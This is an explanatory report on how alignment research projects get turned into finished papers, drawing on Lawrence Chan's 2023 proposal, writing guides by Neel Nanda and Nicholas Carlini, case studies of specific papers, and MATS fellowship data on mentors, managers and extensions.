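# Late-Stage Project Management and Paper Writing in Alignment Research

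## What Lawrence Chan proposed in 2023

Late-stage project management is the work that takes a research project from promising preliminary results to a finished publication. It includes deciding which claims the results support, running the missing experiments, writing the text, coordinating the authors and submitting the paper. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, some projects stop before this point. A stalled project typically has a result that its members believe, code that runs on only one person's machine, and a few plots with axes that only their maker understands. Outsiders can't use any of this because they don't know how many other experiments the team tried, whether the effect holds with a different random seed, or exactly what the team would claim. When the members move on to other jobs, they take most of what they learned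 with them.

In this report, a write-up is any finished public account of a project, whether a forum post or a reviewed paper. A preprint is a paper released publicly, usually on the site arXiv, before or without peer review. A workshop paper is a short paper for a side meeting at a conference, where reviewers often accept work in progress. A conference paper goes through stricter review, and in machine learning it has about the same standing as a journal article in other fields. A mentor is an experienced researcher who sets or approves a junior researcher's direction and judges the results. A research manager keeps projects moving through planning, feedback and coordination, usually without setting the scientific direction. A fellowship is a programme of a few months that pairs junior researchers with mentors. The most relevant one here is MATS, which was still called SERI MATS in 2023.

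According to his short biography, Lawrence Chan had worked at Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit, and had been at ARC Evals since January 2023. ARC Evals was a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested language models for dangerous abilities, and it later became METR. Chan's *What I would do if I wasn’t at ARC Evals* (2023) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 September 2023. It lists nine projects he would consider if he did not already have a job he thought important, ranging from research on the inner workings of neural networks to running a grant fund. He spent about eight hours on the post and warned readers that he was probably wrong about many of the facts in it. The second project on the list was "Getting people to write papers/writing papers myself".

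Chan thought that a lot of good safety work "gets lost or forgotten due to a lack of clear communication", and that much of the value he had added in the previous year and a half came from helping to finish projects and turn them into papers. This was also a lot of what he was doing at ARC Evals at the time. He was already telling people to write up more of their work, and thought he could just do the writing himself. He advised anyone else who wanted the job to look for a project that was already under way, had early results worth pursuing, and could be made into a good paper. He added that they would probably need to have written papers before, for instance in academia.

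In a footnote, Chan wrote that in the worst case he knew of, the best way to understand a lot of the safety research of 2022 was to "hang out at lunch in Constellation", a shared office in Berkeley where many safety researchers work. This only helped people who were there at the time. A PhD student in another city, or someone who joined the office a year later, could not read those conversations, cite them, or find mistakes in them.

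### The four projects he named

Chan supported the claim about his own value with four examples, and said he had helped with each "to various extents". Two have author-contribution statements, so readers can check what he did.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, in which some small networks memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for thousands of steps, and then fairly abruptly start getting the new ones right. They worked out how a small network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113 does the sum, which involves rotations around a circle. They describe Chan as "invaluable to the framing and technical writing". They also credit him with devising one of the measures that track the network's progress during training, and with analysing, in the appendices, how far the findings carry over to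 networks with other random seeds, architectures, prime moduli and regularisation methods (techniques that discourage memorisation).

A sceptical reader asks first for checks like those in the appendix, but a team excited about its main result tends to put them off. Jacob Steinhardt, the last author, also helped to clarify and distil the results, gave a lot of editing and writing feedback, and suggested the idea that frames the paper. The acknowledgements thank Adam Gleave and Chengcheng Tan for substantial editing help. Including Chan, at least four people besides Neel Nanda, the first author, worked on how the result reads. Nanda also thanks a residency programme for hosting him during "the distillation stage", which he treats as a familiar part of a project.

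In the follow-up, *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same internal mechanisms. They trained small networks on a family of group theory problems that includes modular addition. Every network they studied used some version of one general algorithm, but the version varied from one training run to the next. Bilal Chughtai, whom SERI MATS supported throughout, wrote the code, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper. Nanda supervised and mentored the whole project and completed the central algorithm from a version by Sam Marks. Chan provided "significant help clarifying, framing and distilling the results", and helped edit the manuscript. The paper appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

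Chan's role here was close to the job he proposed in his 2023 entry, which was writing up other people's ideas for them. He joined as a third person, neither the mentor nor the one running experiments, and worked on what the results meant and how to present them. But Chughtai, the junior author, still wrote the paper, a difference that matters to anyone thinking of hiring for the job Chan proposed.

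The only evidence for the remaining two examples is Chan's own account. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 as a sequence of four posts on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a way to test an explanation of how a network produces some behaviour. The researcher states which parts of the network matter and what each of them represents. An algorithm then replaces the network's internal values with values taken from other inputs, wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. If the explanation is right, performance should not drop. In one trial, the team's first explanation of how a small language model continues a phrase it has seen before recovered 35 per cent of the model's performance, and a revised one recovered 86 per cent. The main post has no contribution statement and lists its authors alphabetically, so Chan's being listed first doesn't show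 how much he contributed.

"Causal Scrubbing" does have a related-work section, a frank list of limitations and a preferred citation, and elsewhere in his list Chan calls it "our Causal Scrubbing paper". By his standard, a project can be in proper shape without going to a conference. Few people used the method, however. Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight authors, later wrote a review in the comments under the Redwood Research post. He still thought the work "a solid intellectual contribution", and it had helped lead his own team to give up on interpretability, but as far as he could tell it had not much influenced anyone else. He guessed that this was because the method is annoying to implement and makes researchers' explanations look bad, and because the field was not very interested in checking whether its explanations were faithful. A reply pointed to a handful of people who had used it.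 Only part of this is a failure of communication, though Shlegeris conceded that he and his co-authors had not persuaded many readers that a low score was damning. Researchers may have their own reasons not to use a result even when it is clearly written up.

Chan's last example is the ARC Evals report. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 and Claude to software that let them act on a computer. They gave the resulting agents 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to running a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. Chan is sixth of thirteen authors, and the report does not list individual contributions, though the acknowledgments list Ajeya Cotra, who is not an author, for help with drafting. The team wanted to state that these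 agents were far from being able to copy themselves and survive in the wild, and also that the tests gave no such assurance about the next generation of models. A careless draft could easily have lost one of these points, which is why a report like this would need somebody to worry about its claims.

The examples are decent evidence that Chan did this work and that his co-authors valued it, but much weaker evidence that the papers depended on him. Nanda also had help from Steinhardt and two editors, and Chughtai had help from Nanda. Nobody knows how the papers would have differed without Chan, or whether they would have come out a few months late or not at all, and a funder would be paying for that difference.

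### His two doubts, and the shortage of mentors

Chan listed a few "core uncertainties" for each project. For this one, he wondered how likely the problem was to go away by itself as the community matured and researchers got more practice with write-ups. He also wondered how valuable the writing was, and whether it had to "funge against" technical research, meaning that time spent on papers would be taken from experiments.

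Practice surely helps individual researchers, but whether it helps the field depends on how fast the field grows. If the number of alignment researchers doubles every year, about half of them are always in their first year, however well the others have learned to write. Chan's later comments offer a little evidence that the field can still improve. In December 2024, he judged one of his old posts about research habits much less necessary than when he wrote it, because alignment researchers had moved towards empirical work and several people had since published the same advice. But that post was about getting quickly to a first concrete result, and a field can get better at that while accumulating unfinished papers.

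Late-stage work competes with other research for people's time, but the contribution statements show that a good share of it is itself research that the original team had not got round to. On the grokking paper, Chan's writing and his experiments were parts of one job, because deciding what the paper could claim meant finding out whether the result held for other networks. An hour spent this way is not simply lost to science, but it does take somebody who could be running a project of their own, and the field has few such people. Chan was short of time himself. The last entry on his list, about writing blog posts, names half a dozen that he had started in the past year and not had time to finish, including an account of a colleague's views and a defence of related-work sections.

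Other entries in the same list discuss how few such people there were. Under community building, Chan wrote that the field had done very well at recruiting students but had comparatively few senior researchers, which left it badly short of team leads and mentors. He thought fellowships such as SERI MATS did a mediocre job of getting people their first research opportunities, and that the step from there to a full-time research job went poorly. He attributed this mainly to too little mentorship for juniors, too little research management inside organisations, or both, and he thought a shortage of concrete projects that juniors could take on alone made it worse.

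He did not tie this to the entry on papers, but the two problems feed each other. A junior researcher with a promising result and no experienced colleague has nobody to tell them which claim is the interesting one or which missing experiment a reviewer will ask for, and that is how a project ends up as a notebook and a few plots. The person who could rescue it needs to have written papers before, and that is roughly the person whom the fellowships want as a mentor. If they spend three months on one manuscript, they are not supervising anyone else's. Finished papers also help with the shortage, more slowly. Chan suggested that publishing early work from a research agenda, to prove that it is viable in academia, would make it much easier to recruit senior academics, and he wanted those recruits partly because they could mentor. (By the end of 2024 he thought that more and more mentors had gone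 back to research of their own.)

So a project that finishes papers by using up mentors' time may not be much of a gain. The project looks more worthwhile if the work is done by someone who has experience writing papers but doesn't want to supervise, or if the junior author learns enough from one rescued paper to finish the next without help. Chan doesn't discuss who the experienced writers might be, but one of the first comments on his post contained an offer from the research firm Arb to write up other people's projects.

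### What he did next

Chan later reviewed his own post, and he had by then tried several of the things on it. Chan left ARC Evals about six weeks after publishing the list. Over the following months he worked on interpretability, organised a workshop on it at ICML 2024, and did some late-stage project management and paper writing, including some for METR, the team he had just left. In August 2024 he rejoined METR. (He has since left again: on the forum LessWrong, the profile of LawrenceC now gives his employer as Cal OES, California's emergency-services office.)

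In hindsight, he thought leaving had been a mistake, even if it had made sense at the time. He thought his interpretability ideas had not been that great. He was also unsure how much the workshop had done for safety, although so many people came that fire rules kept some out. He had also undervalued METR's resources and how much he could do there.

Chan did not include paper writing among these regrets. In correcting the list, he would have replaced recruiting senior academics with working on AI policy through governments' AI safety institutes, and blog posts in general with posts that teach what everyone in the field should know, but he left the entry on papers unchanged. This is at best slight evidence in its favour, since he did not write that the months he spent on other people's papers had been worth it, or name any paper that came out because of them. He regretted giving up his position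 at METR, where he had already been doing a lot of this work. Someone can probably follow his suggestion without quitting their job, and may well do it better with an employer's projects and colleagues within reach.

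## From preliminary results to a finished paper

Neel Nanda, one of the people Chan helped, has since written a guide to this work. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) draws on more than twenty papers he had supervised, mostly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a trained network is running. The guide starts roughly where Chan's stalled projects stop, with most of the technical research done. Nicholas Carlini's *How to win a best paper award* (2026) covers much of the same ground for a neighbouring field, attacks on machine-learning systems. The two guides agree on most of the craft, but Carlini is much more willing to abandon a project.

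### Deciding whether to write

Projects rarely feel done, so a team that waits for that feeling may never start writing. Nanda suggests listing what the team has learned, showing the list to someone outside the team if possible, and asking how comfortable the team would be defending each item with real evidence. The next questions are why anyone else would care and which parts were hard to do. An outsider helps because the team has usually forgotten what is surprising about its own work. If the outsider keeps returning to a result the team thought was a side issue, the paper may need to be about that result. If nobody wants to defend anything on the list, the team should go back to experiments, which Nanda considers normal.

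The team can also drop the project. Carlini starts about five times as many papers as he finishes, and would drop a so-so paper at 90 per cent complete if something far better came along. He thinks a few papers matter perhaps a hundred times as much as others, so finishing the last tenth of an ordinary one is a bad use of time. He often writes the best conclusion he could hope for before doing any research, and drops the project if that conclusion only repeats the results. Daniel Tan, who writes about alignment, came to a similar view in February 2026 and resolved to be much more decisive about dropping work that isn't excellent. He called this mostly a memo to himself and warned that some readers may need the opposite advice.

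If Carlini is right, some of the lost work that bothered Chan was not worth saving. But the rule depends on judging a paper's importance before the paper exists, which Carlini calls remarkably hard, and he admits that a new idea always sounds more exciting than one you have been working on for months. The rule also suits people with plenty of ideas and an established name better than it suits a junior researcher in a fellowship, who has one project and may have nothing to show after dropping it. As a fallback, Carlini suggests turning a result that is true but small into a workshop paper or a blog post and moving on, which seems right.

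### Choosing the claims

Nanda recommends reducing the project to one to three specific claims, ideally with one to three key experiments supporting each. He reasons that readers rarely remember more than a few sentences, so if the authors don't choose which details to leave out, readers may forget the important ones.

How strongly to word a claim depends on the evidence for it. An existence proof ("we found at least one case where this happens") needs only one trustworthy example. A systematic claim ("this generally happens") needs evidence from a wide range of cases, which in practice means more models, datasets and random seeds. When the experiments support a conclusion but don't establish it, it is more honest to hedge, with wording such as "there is suggestive evidence that". Stronger claims make papers more interesting, so drafts tend to overstate their results. A typical example is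 an abstract that makes claims about "language models" when the results cover only one model.

Researchers also have to say which part of their work is new. Nanda gives an example from his work on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Earlier research had already shown, using a fairly complicated probe, that the network tracks the state of the board. Nanda showed that a simple linear probe was enough, and he had to be careful not to take credit for the earlier finding.

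Carlini is stricter and allows only one idea per paper. He thinks readers of a paper with several ideas will remember none of them, and that trouble finding a title is a sign that the paper covers too much. The grokking paper is a good test of this rule, because Nanda says it was "more like two papers".

### Two papers in one

In their paper, Nanda and colleagues first claim to have fully reverse engineered a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. Given inputs $a$ and $b$, the network computes sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$ for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. It combines them, using trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$. It then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum when $c$ is correct. A wrong answer can score well at one frequency, but its scores mostly cancel out when the network adds them across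 its five main frequencies, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

This is a strong claim about one specific network, and the team supported it with several kinds of evidence. The weights and activations showed regular periodic patterns. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained most of each neuron's behaviour. The matrix that turns neuron activity into answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five main frequencies. The team also ran ablations, which test what a component does by removing it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its loss (its error score) by 70 per cent. This last result is the strongest evidence, because a network that relied on something else should have got worse.

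The second claim is that the mechanism forms gradually, well before the network suddenly starts getting new examples right. To show this, the team measured throughout training how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. In the main run, the network memorised its examples for about 1,400 passes through the data, then built the mechanism until about pass 9,400. The sudden improvement came after that, as the network lost what it had memorised.

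Both claims had to fit within one conference page limit. They could go in one paper because the second depends on the first. Nobody can track the five frequencies through training without knowing that they matter. Carlini could count this as one idea, that taking a network apart gives you a way to measure its progress, with the algorithm as support. So the two rules differ less in practice than they seem to. A team with two claims can ask whether a reader needs the first to understand the second, and if not, the team probably has two papers.

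The framing had also changed since the first public version. Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), a long forum post with a code notebook, opened with its most important claim, that grokking is deeply related to phase changes, which are sudden improvements in some ability during training. The post supported this claim by examining several toy tasks. In the paper, the additional tasks are in an appendix. So is some of the more interesting speculation, which Nanda later regretted putting there.

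### Checking before drafting

Researchers should check their results before polishing the draft, because a polished draft makes people reluctant to find out that a result is wrong. Nanda would verify at least 75 per cent of the experiments worth mentioning in the paper, and ideally all of them. For the critical ones, he recommends a new implementation, preferably using a different approach, because rerunning the old code would reproduce any bug in it.

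A team with a new method also has to compare it with the best alternative. Researchers tend to spend weeks tuning their own method and an afternoon on the alternative, which shows only that theirs works at all. If the method makes three changes to standard practice, they should remove them one at a time to see which ones help. They should record which results they predicted and which they explained afterwards, and show randomly chosen examples next to the striking ones. By this point they often understand the problem well enough to replace several vague experiments with one decisive one.

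Nanda distrusts any exploratory result weaker than $p < 0.001$. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Someone who makes a hundred comparisons with no real effect should expect about five to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, and only 0.1 on average to pass 0.001. Exploratory research involves a lot of comparisons, many of which nobody writes down. Nanda also quotes figures from Gordon and colleagues (2021) on 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings: 74 per cent of findings with p-values of 0.005 or below replicated, against 28 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05. These figures are a good reason to distrust 0.05, but they don't show that 0.001 is the right threshold, and psychology experiments differ from machine-learning ones. Nanda concedes that formal statistical tests are fairly rare in machine learning. For most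 alignment projects, the practical equivalent is to run more seeds and report how much the results vary.

### A well-checked paper that was wrong

The universality paper shows that even extensive checks of this kind can miss a mistake. Chughtai and colleagues moved from modular addition to other mathematical groups, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. In their proposed algorithm, the network represents each group element $g$ as a matrix $\rho(g)$ and multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, $a$ and $b$. It then scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$, the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for $abc^{-1}$. This score is largest when $c$ is correct.

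Nanda came up with the algorithm before the team had its key evidence, so the evidence tested a real prediction and seemed to confirm it. In the main network, the algorithm's predictions explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Removing the components the algorithm relied on ruined performance, while removing the others did no harm. The team repeated the analysis on seven groups and two network designs, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of its networks implemented the algorithm.

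According to Nanda, who had felt very confident, follow-up work found that the networks were actually doing something else, which also involved representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups with matrices. He now tells authors to ask, among other things, whether their evidence could be true and their claim still false. That may have happened here. The ablations showed that the neurons contained the product of the two matrices and that the network needed it, but they gave much less evidence about how the neurons computed it. A different algorithm that left the same traces could have passed the same tests. To rule it out, the team would have needed an experiment whose result would differ between the two algorithms, which is hard to design before anybody has thought of the second one.

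The paper was clearly written and passed review at a major conference, but it still contained the error. Its precise claims and public code probably made the error easier for others to find.

### Drafting

In Nanda's drafting process, authors start with a short summary and expand it in stages. They first write the claims and evidence as bullet points, then outline the introduction, then the whole paper. Next they collect the results and make rough figures, and only then write full prose and edit it. At every stage they stop and get feedback, which is much easier to give on an outline than on eight dense pages. Authors without a mentor can swap drafts with someone else who is writing a paper. For each part of the outline, Nanda asks what would go wrong without it, and cuts the part if there is no good answer. It is also a bad sign if a reader is asked for the main point and gives a different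 one.

Nanda recommends, "only half joking", spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. Far more people read an abstract than a methods section, and he estimates that readers spend roughly the same total time on each of the four. The rule can't cover the time needed for experiments and checks, but it is a useful corrective for authors who write the abstract on the night of the deadline. He suggests switching to writing a month before the deadline.

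Carlini has similar priorities. He often rewrites an abstract four or five times, and thinks a figure should be split if its main point can't be stated in one sentence. He and Nanda differ on hedging. Carlini's abstracts state the result without caveats, as long as that version is true, whereas Nanda likes to use the last sentence or two to tell readers how strong the evidence is. Nanda's habit seems safer for alignment work, where people may quote an abstract in an argument about policy. They also disagree about conclusions. Nanda often finds them useless and is happy to skip them, while Carlini uses them to tell the reader what the work means.

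### Choosing a venue

In an earlier post, *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda wrote that the form of a write-up matters little if it presents strong evidence clearly. A forum post is the quickest option and leaves room for hunches and practical tips. A preprint is easier for academics to cite. A workshop suits a small or unfinished result, and a conference adds a credential. Nanda has a low opinion of peer review as a way to find the truth but accepts that a first-author paper at a top conference can help someone's career a lot, especially if it is one of their first two. He tells the people he mentors to spend most of the project on the best science they can do and package it for the conference at the end. Before posting the preprint, they should undo any changes that made the paper worse.

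The grokking project went through nearly all of these forms. It went to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference whose published calendar gives most of the dates.

| Event | Date | Days after the first post |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 15 August 2022 | 0 |
| ICLR submission deadline | 28 September 2022 | 44 |
| Preprint | 12 January 2023 | 150 |
| ICLR decisions | 21 January 2023 | 159 |
| Conference opens | 1 May 2023 | 259 |

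The team had about six weeks to turn a public post into a submission, though it started with a detailed notebook and could revise the paper later. The decision took another 115 days. This delay did little harm because anyone who needed the result could already read the post. It would have mattered more if the team had kept everything private until ICLR accepted the paper.

ICLR accepted the paper by Nanda and colleagues for an oral presentation and listed it in the top 25 per cent. In a later review of the post, Nanda was still unsure whether peer review had been worth the effort. He guessed that less than half of the project's benefit to the field came from peer review, and that going viral on Twitter had done much more to make people aware of the work. But he thought submitting the paper had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better, largely thanks to Chan, who did almost all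 of the work of getting it through.

Whatever the venue, the authors should release their code. If they have time, Nanda advises them to make sure it runs on a fresh machine, write instructions with links to the models and data, and add a notebook that demonstrates the main parts. Reviews may then take several rounds. Most of Carlini's award-winning papers were rejected at least once before being accepted, and one was rejected four times. He thinks this helped, because confused reviewers forced the authors to make their arguments clearer. If a reviewer insists on an experiment that is off the main point, Carlini runs it and returns to the main idea as soon as he can.

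### Does writing displace research?

Chan worried that papers would take time away from technical research. Nanda thinks people who see writing as time taken from research underrate it, because writing makes them clarify their thinking and notice holes and missing experiments. He says people often report that they didn't really understand their project until they wrote it up.

The grokking paper supports Nanda, since its experiments improved while it was being prepared for the conference. But writing up the universality paper did not reveal that the algorithm was wrong, so a write-up will not always expose a serious error. Nanda also limits his defence to "at least for the first draft". Formatting the paper and completing the related-work section may win readers or please reviewers, but this work seldom reveals a missing experiment. All of this evidence comes from people who finish many papers.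 Without a comparison between similar projects with and without a write-up, it is hard to say how much a month of writing slows or speeds up research.

Nanda's argument is also mainly about people writing up their own work. Chan had in mind someone writing other people's papers, and in that case whether the trade is worth it depends on how much of the job needs someone that experienced.

### What an outsider can take over

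Some of the information exists only in the original researchers' heads, such as how many things they tried before they got the good plot, which results they predicted, how they picked their examples and which settings behave unpredictably. An outside writer can't learn this from a folder of code, so the writer needs to interview the researchers before they start other jobs and forget. The researchers should also have the final say on the limitations and on how strongly to state each claim, because they know best where the evidence is weak.

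An outsider may be the better choice for several other tasks. Someone who didn't write the original code is less likely to repeat its mistakes when re-implementing an experiment, and someone with no attachment to the new method will probably try harder to make the baseline perform well. A newcomer also notices undefined terms that the team stopped noticing months ago. Running extra seeds, making figures, writing the related work section, cleaning up code and formatting for the conference require competence and patience more than knowledge of the project's history. Replies to reviewers usually need both an outsider and a team member, since the outsider can draft them but may not know why the team rejected an obvious alternative.

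At least one alignment researcher had already outsourced much of this work when Chan published his list. In a comment on the post, Arb said it had recently done a write-up and conference submission for Alex Turner, and offered to mentor anyone who wanted to try providing the same service.

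## Who helps projects get finished

Arb's job for Turner is a useful case because the people involved published who did what, and the writer recorded the hours. Few teams hire a writer, though. They are more likely to get help from a mentor or research manager, funding for extra months, or an organisation that adopts the project. The number of hours a team gets varies a lot between these kinds of help, and with most of them the original researchers still do the writing.

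### An outside writer

The paper was almost certainly *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which describes a way to steer a language model without retraining it. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", records its internal activity at one layer for each, and subtracts the second from the first. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it processes other text pushes the output towards the first prompt. In one example, the unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, and the steered model continued it with a declaration of love.

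The project already had a public forum post by David Udell, which relied mostly on striking examples like this one. Four people shared the job that Chan had imagined one person doing. Gavin Leech, who runs Arb with Misha Yagudin, was the paper's technical writer. Monte MacDiarmid ran additional experiments, Lisa Thiergart helped manage the project, and Turner coordinated the work, found the money and gave feedback.

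They ran tests as well as tidying the post. The team took 300,000 web documents, half of them containing wedding-related words, and showed that a "weddings" vector made the model better at predicting the sentences about weddings. The same vector barely changed the model's accuracy on nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences. In *Favourite things of 2023*, Leech lists the job as "testing and writeup", which fits the previous section's point that much late-stage work is research.

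In *Research*, a list of his publications, Leech puts his own contribution at 190 hours, or nearly five full-time weeks. That time would cost about $12,000 to $16,000 at the hourly equivalent of a MATS research manager's salary, and a consultancy may well charge more. The 190 hours exclude the time of everyone else, including Juan Vazquez, another Arb researcher, who joined the author list later.

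A paper that depends on beating its rivals gets harder to finish the longer it takes. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* went through five public versions between August 2023 and October 2024. One of the later versions claimed state-of-the-art results (better than any published method) on making text less toxic and on turning negative text positive. The version for ICLR 2025, which introduced the current title, drops this claim. It reports that the method reduced toxicity by 20 per cent on one standard set of prompts, while the best rival reduced it by 29 per cent. On text from /pol/, an abusive message board, the figures were 6 and 37 per cent, and steering made the output much less fluent. Turner and colleagues explain that stronger methods had come out since their first tests, and that their own method did not reliably beat the others across datasets.

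Leech still lists the paper as a preprint, but other researchers have built on the method. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, averages the difference over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one. It appeared in 2024 at ACL, a major conference on language technology. Turner co-wrote it, so this isn't independent uptake. A 2025 workshop paper, *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tests the whole family of methods and examines their drawbacks. It is hard to say how much of this later work needed Arb's write-up, since the forum post was already public.

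An outside writer seems most useful when the team believes its result and can answer questions about it, but nobody on the team has five weeks to spare. Hiring one still leaves the team with some work. Turner had to coordinate and give feedback, and somebody had to run the new experiments.

### A research manager

In its *Research Manager* posting, updated on 29 October 2026, MATS asks managers to talk to fellows and mentors, find out what each project needs, and make sure it has a solid plan for finishing. Managers may also give feedback on papers or join the research team in a supporting role, and some have co-authored conference papers they supported. The pay is $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London.

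MATS managers can specialise in theory, engineering, management or communication. The communication specialism, which includes helping fellows present their research and contributing to publications, is closest to the job Chan proposed. But Chan thought the person would probably need to have written papers before, which MATS does not require. It asks for two to five years' experience in some mix of management, research, policy work and mentoring, and counts a PhD as an advantage.

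In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes describes doing this work in London in 2025, mostly with fellows who had stayed on after the main programme. Holmes had spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. Holmes met each fellow for about half an hour a week to review progress, plan experiments, look for weaknesses in proposals, set goals and prepare for the next mentor meeting. Holmes spent about another hour per fellow, unevenly spread, on everything else, including comments on drafts, job and grant applications, and logistics. Holmes found that a deep technical understanding of the project often wasn't necessary. Pushing back was harder, and Holmes warns that a manager who is too supportive early on can let a fellow spend weeks on uninformative experiments.

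Holmes would need almost two and a half years at 90 minutes a week to spend 190 hours on one project, as Leech did on *Activation Addition*. A manager can notice in week six that nobody has started the paper, and can later read the draft, but somebody else has to write it.

The figures from ERA, a Cambridge fellowship on existential risks, are similar. In 2023 its managers spent up to half an hour a week per fellow giving feedback on work, and another hour or two on the final outputs after the fellowship. Over ten weeks, that adds up to between one and seven hours per fellow. Weekly goals helped some fellows avoid bad plans, such as relying on a software implementation that turned out not to exist. Most fellows found it considerably more valuable to discuss the substance of their research with their mentors than with their managers, and some thought the managers were too junior.

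Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, estimates in a MATS recruitment post that a manager who looks after about six fellows adds roughly the output of one more fellow. He bases this on fellows' reports that research management helped them get 18 per cent more done, on average, during the programme. Filan considers it plausible, but not obvious, that the numbers can be taken at face value. Fellows have to guess how their summer would have gone without a manager, and they can get more done without finishing a paper. The benefit also varies, and one former fellow commented under the post that having a manager had more than doubled their productivity.

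Even if the true figure is lower, managers are fairly cheap. When each manager has six fellows, the salary is $5,000 to $7,000 per fellow for a 12-week programme. A manager looks like good value for a team that knows what its paper should say but keeps missing its own deadlines, though one won't do much for a team that can't tell whether its result is real.

Researchers can also do the job for a few months. Someone who managed six groups on another fellowship, MARS, in the winter of 2025–26 recommends a contract of about three months to researchers who already have a first-author paper. They would see how several teams succeed and fail, which would take more than a year to learn by joining one project after another. But their own research stops and may lose momentum. These contractors would bring the paper-writing experience that Chan wanted, but they would have little time to use it, because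 five groups of three or four junior researchers leave less than three hours a week per person, even in a full 40-hour week.

### A mentor

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor over a 12-week programme, plus messages in between. Some mentors give much more. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. The mentor of a more philosophical stream offers an hour alone with each fellow and a two-hour group meeting.

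A mentor often spends no more time on a project than a manager does, but can say which claim is worth making and whether the evidence supports it. In MATS's large shared stream, where mentors from several organisations run projects together, the primary mentor is the main decision-maker at key milestones. Mentors are less able to speed up a slow project. Arthur Conmy, who mentors interpretability projects, tells applicants that steering a project is easier than teaching someone from scratch to execute quickly.

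The main drawback of a mentor's help is that it takes time from their own research or from another fellow. A team should therefore save its questions about claims and missing experiments for the mentor, and ask someone else about formatting and references. But if the team still doesn't know its main claim, even a lot of help from a manager or writer probably won't replace an hour with someone who knows the field.

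### What alumni say about the whole package

Fellows at MATS get mentors, managers, money and colleagues together, so it is hard to separate their effects. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 replied (46 per cent). Of those who replied, 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, at 45 per cent.

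MATS also asked respondents what difference the programme had made to these publications, and 78 per cent said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. When asked about timing, 24 per cent said the programme made the work come out sooner, including 10 per cent who said more than six months sooner. Only 8 per cent said it made the quality "much higher".

These answers suggest that the fellowship did more to get work published at all than to transform its quality. But more than half of the alumni did not reply, and those with no results from the programme were probably less likely to. MATS also does not separate "possibly", a weak answer, from "probably". The 78 per cent is presumably a share of those who had published something, since only 68 per cent of all respondents had. And because the survey covers the whole programme, it can't separate the effect of a manager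 from that of a mentor or a paid summer. Alumni rated their peers slightly above their mentors, with 82 per cent calling their peers a significant part of the value or the most valuable part, against 72 per cent for mentorship.

One survey respondent complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a bit of time away from research. Milestones like these help a programme keep projects on track, but they also take time from fellows who are already on track.

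MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* summarises a newer survey with 123 replies. Alumni mostly credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV, rather than with directly improving their skills. This slightly weakens the hope that a junior researcher who gets help with one paper will finish the next alone. The survey was voluntary and attracted the more engaged and successful alumni, so it probably overstates how well fellows do.

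### An extension

Some projects mainly need more time. MATS fellows who show strong research potential can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding and mentorship, and about 80 per cent of applicants in recent cohorts received it. At the summer 2023 stipend of $4,800 a month, six months would cost about $29,000 and a year about $58,000, excluding office space and computing. This is more than the rough estimate for Leech's time, but it pays for someone who already knows the project and can run the missing experiments.

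The best available numbers on what happens after the program are in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of an analysis dated 10 May 2026. The analysis is unsigned but looks like internal MATS work, because it draws on MATS's own application, mentor and alumni records and recommends changes to how MATS selects fellows. It labels cohorts with numbers such as 6.0 and 6.1 without explaining the ".1". The ".1" groups are most likely the fellows who went on to the extension, since the analysis counts each fellow under their latest cohort.

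| Cohort | Published, ".0" group | Published, ".1" group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | no entry |

Across cohorts 5 to 7, 87 of 104 fellows (84 per cent) in the ".1" groups had at least one publication, compared with 59 of 95 (62 per cent) in the other groups.

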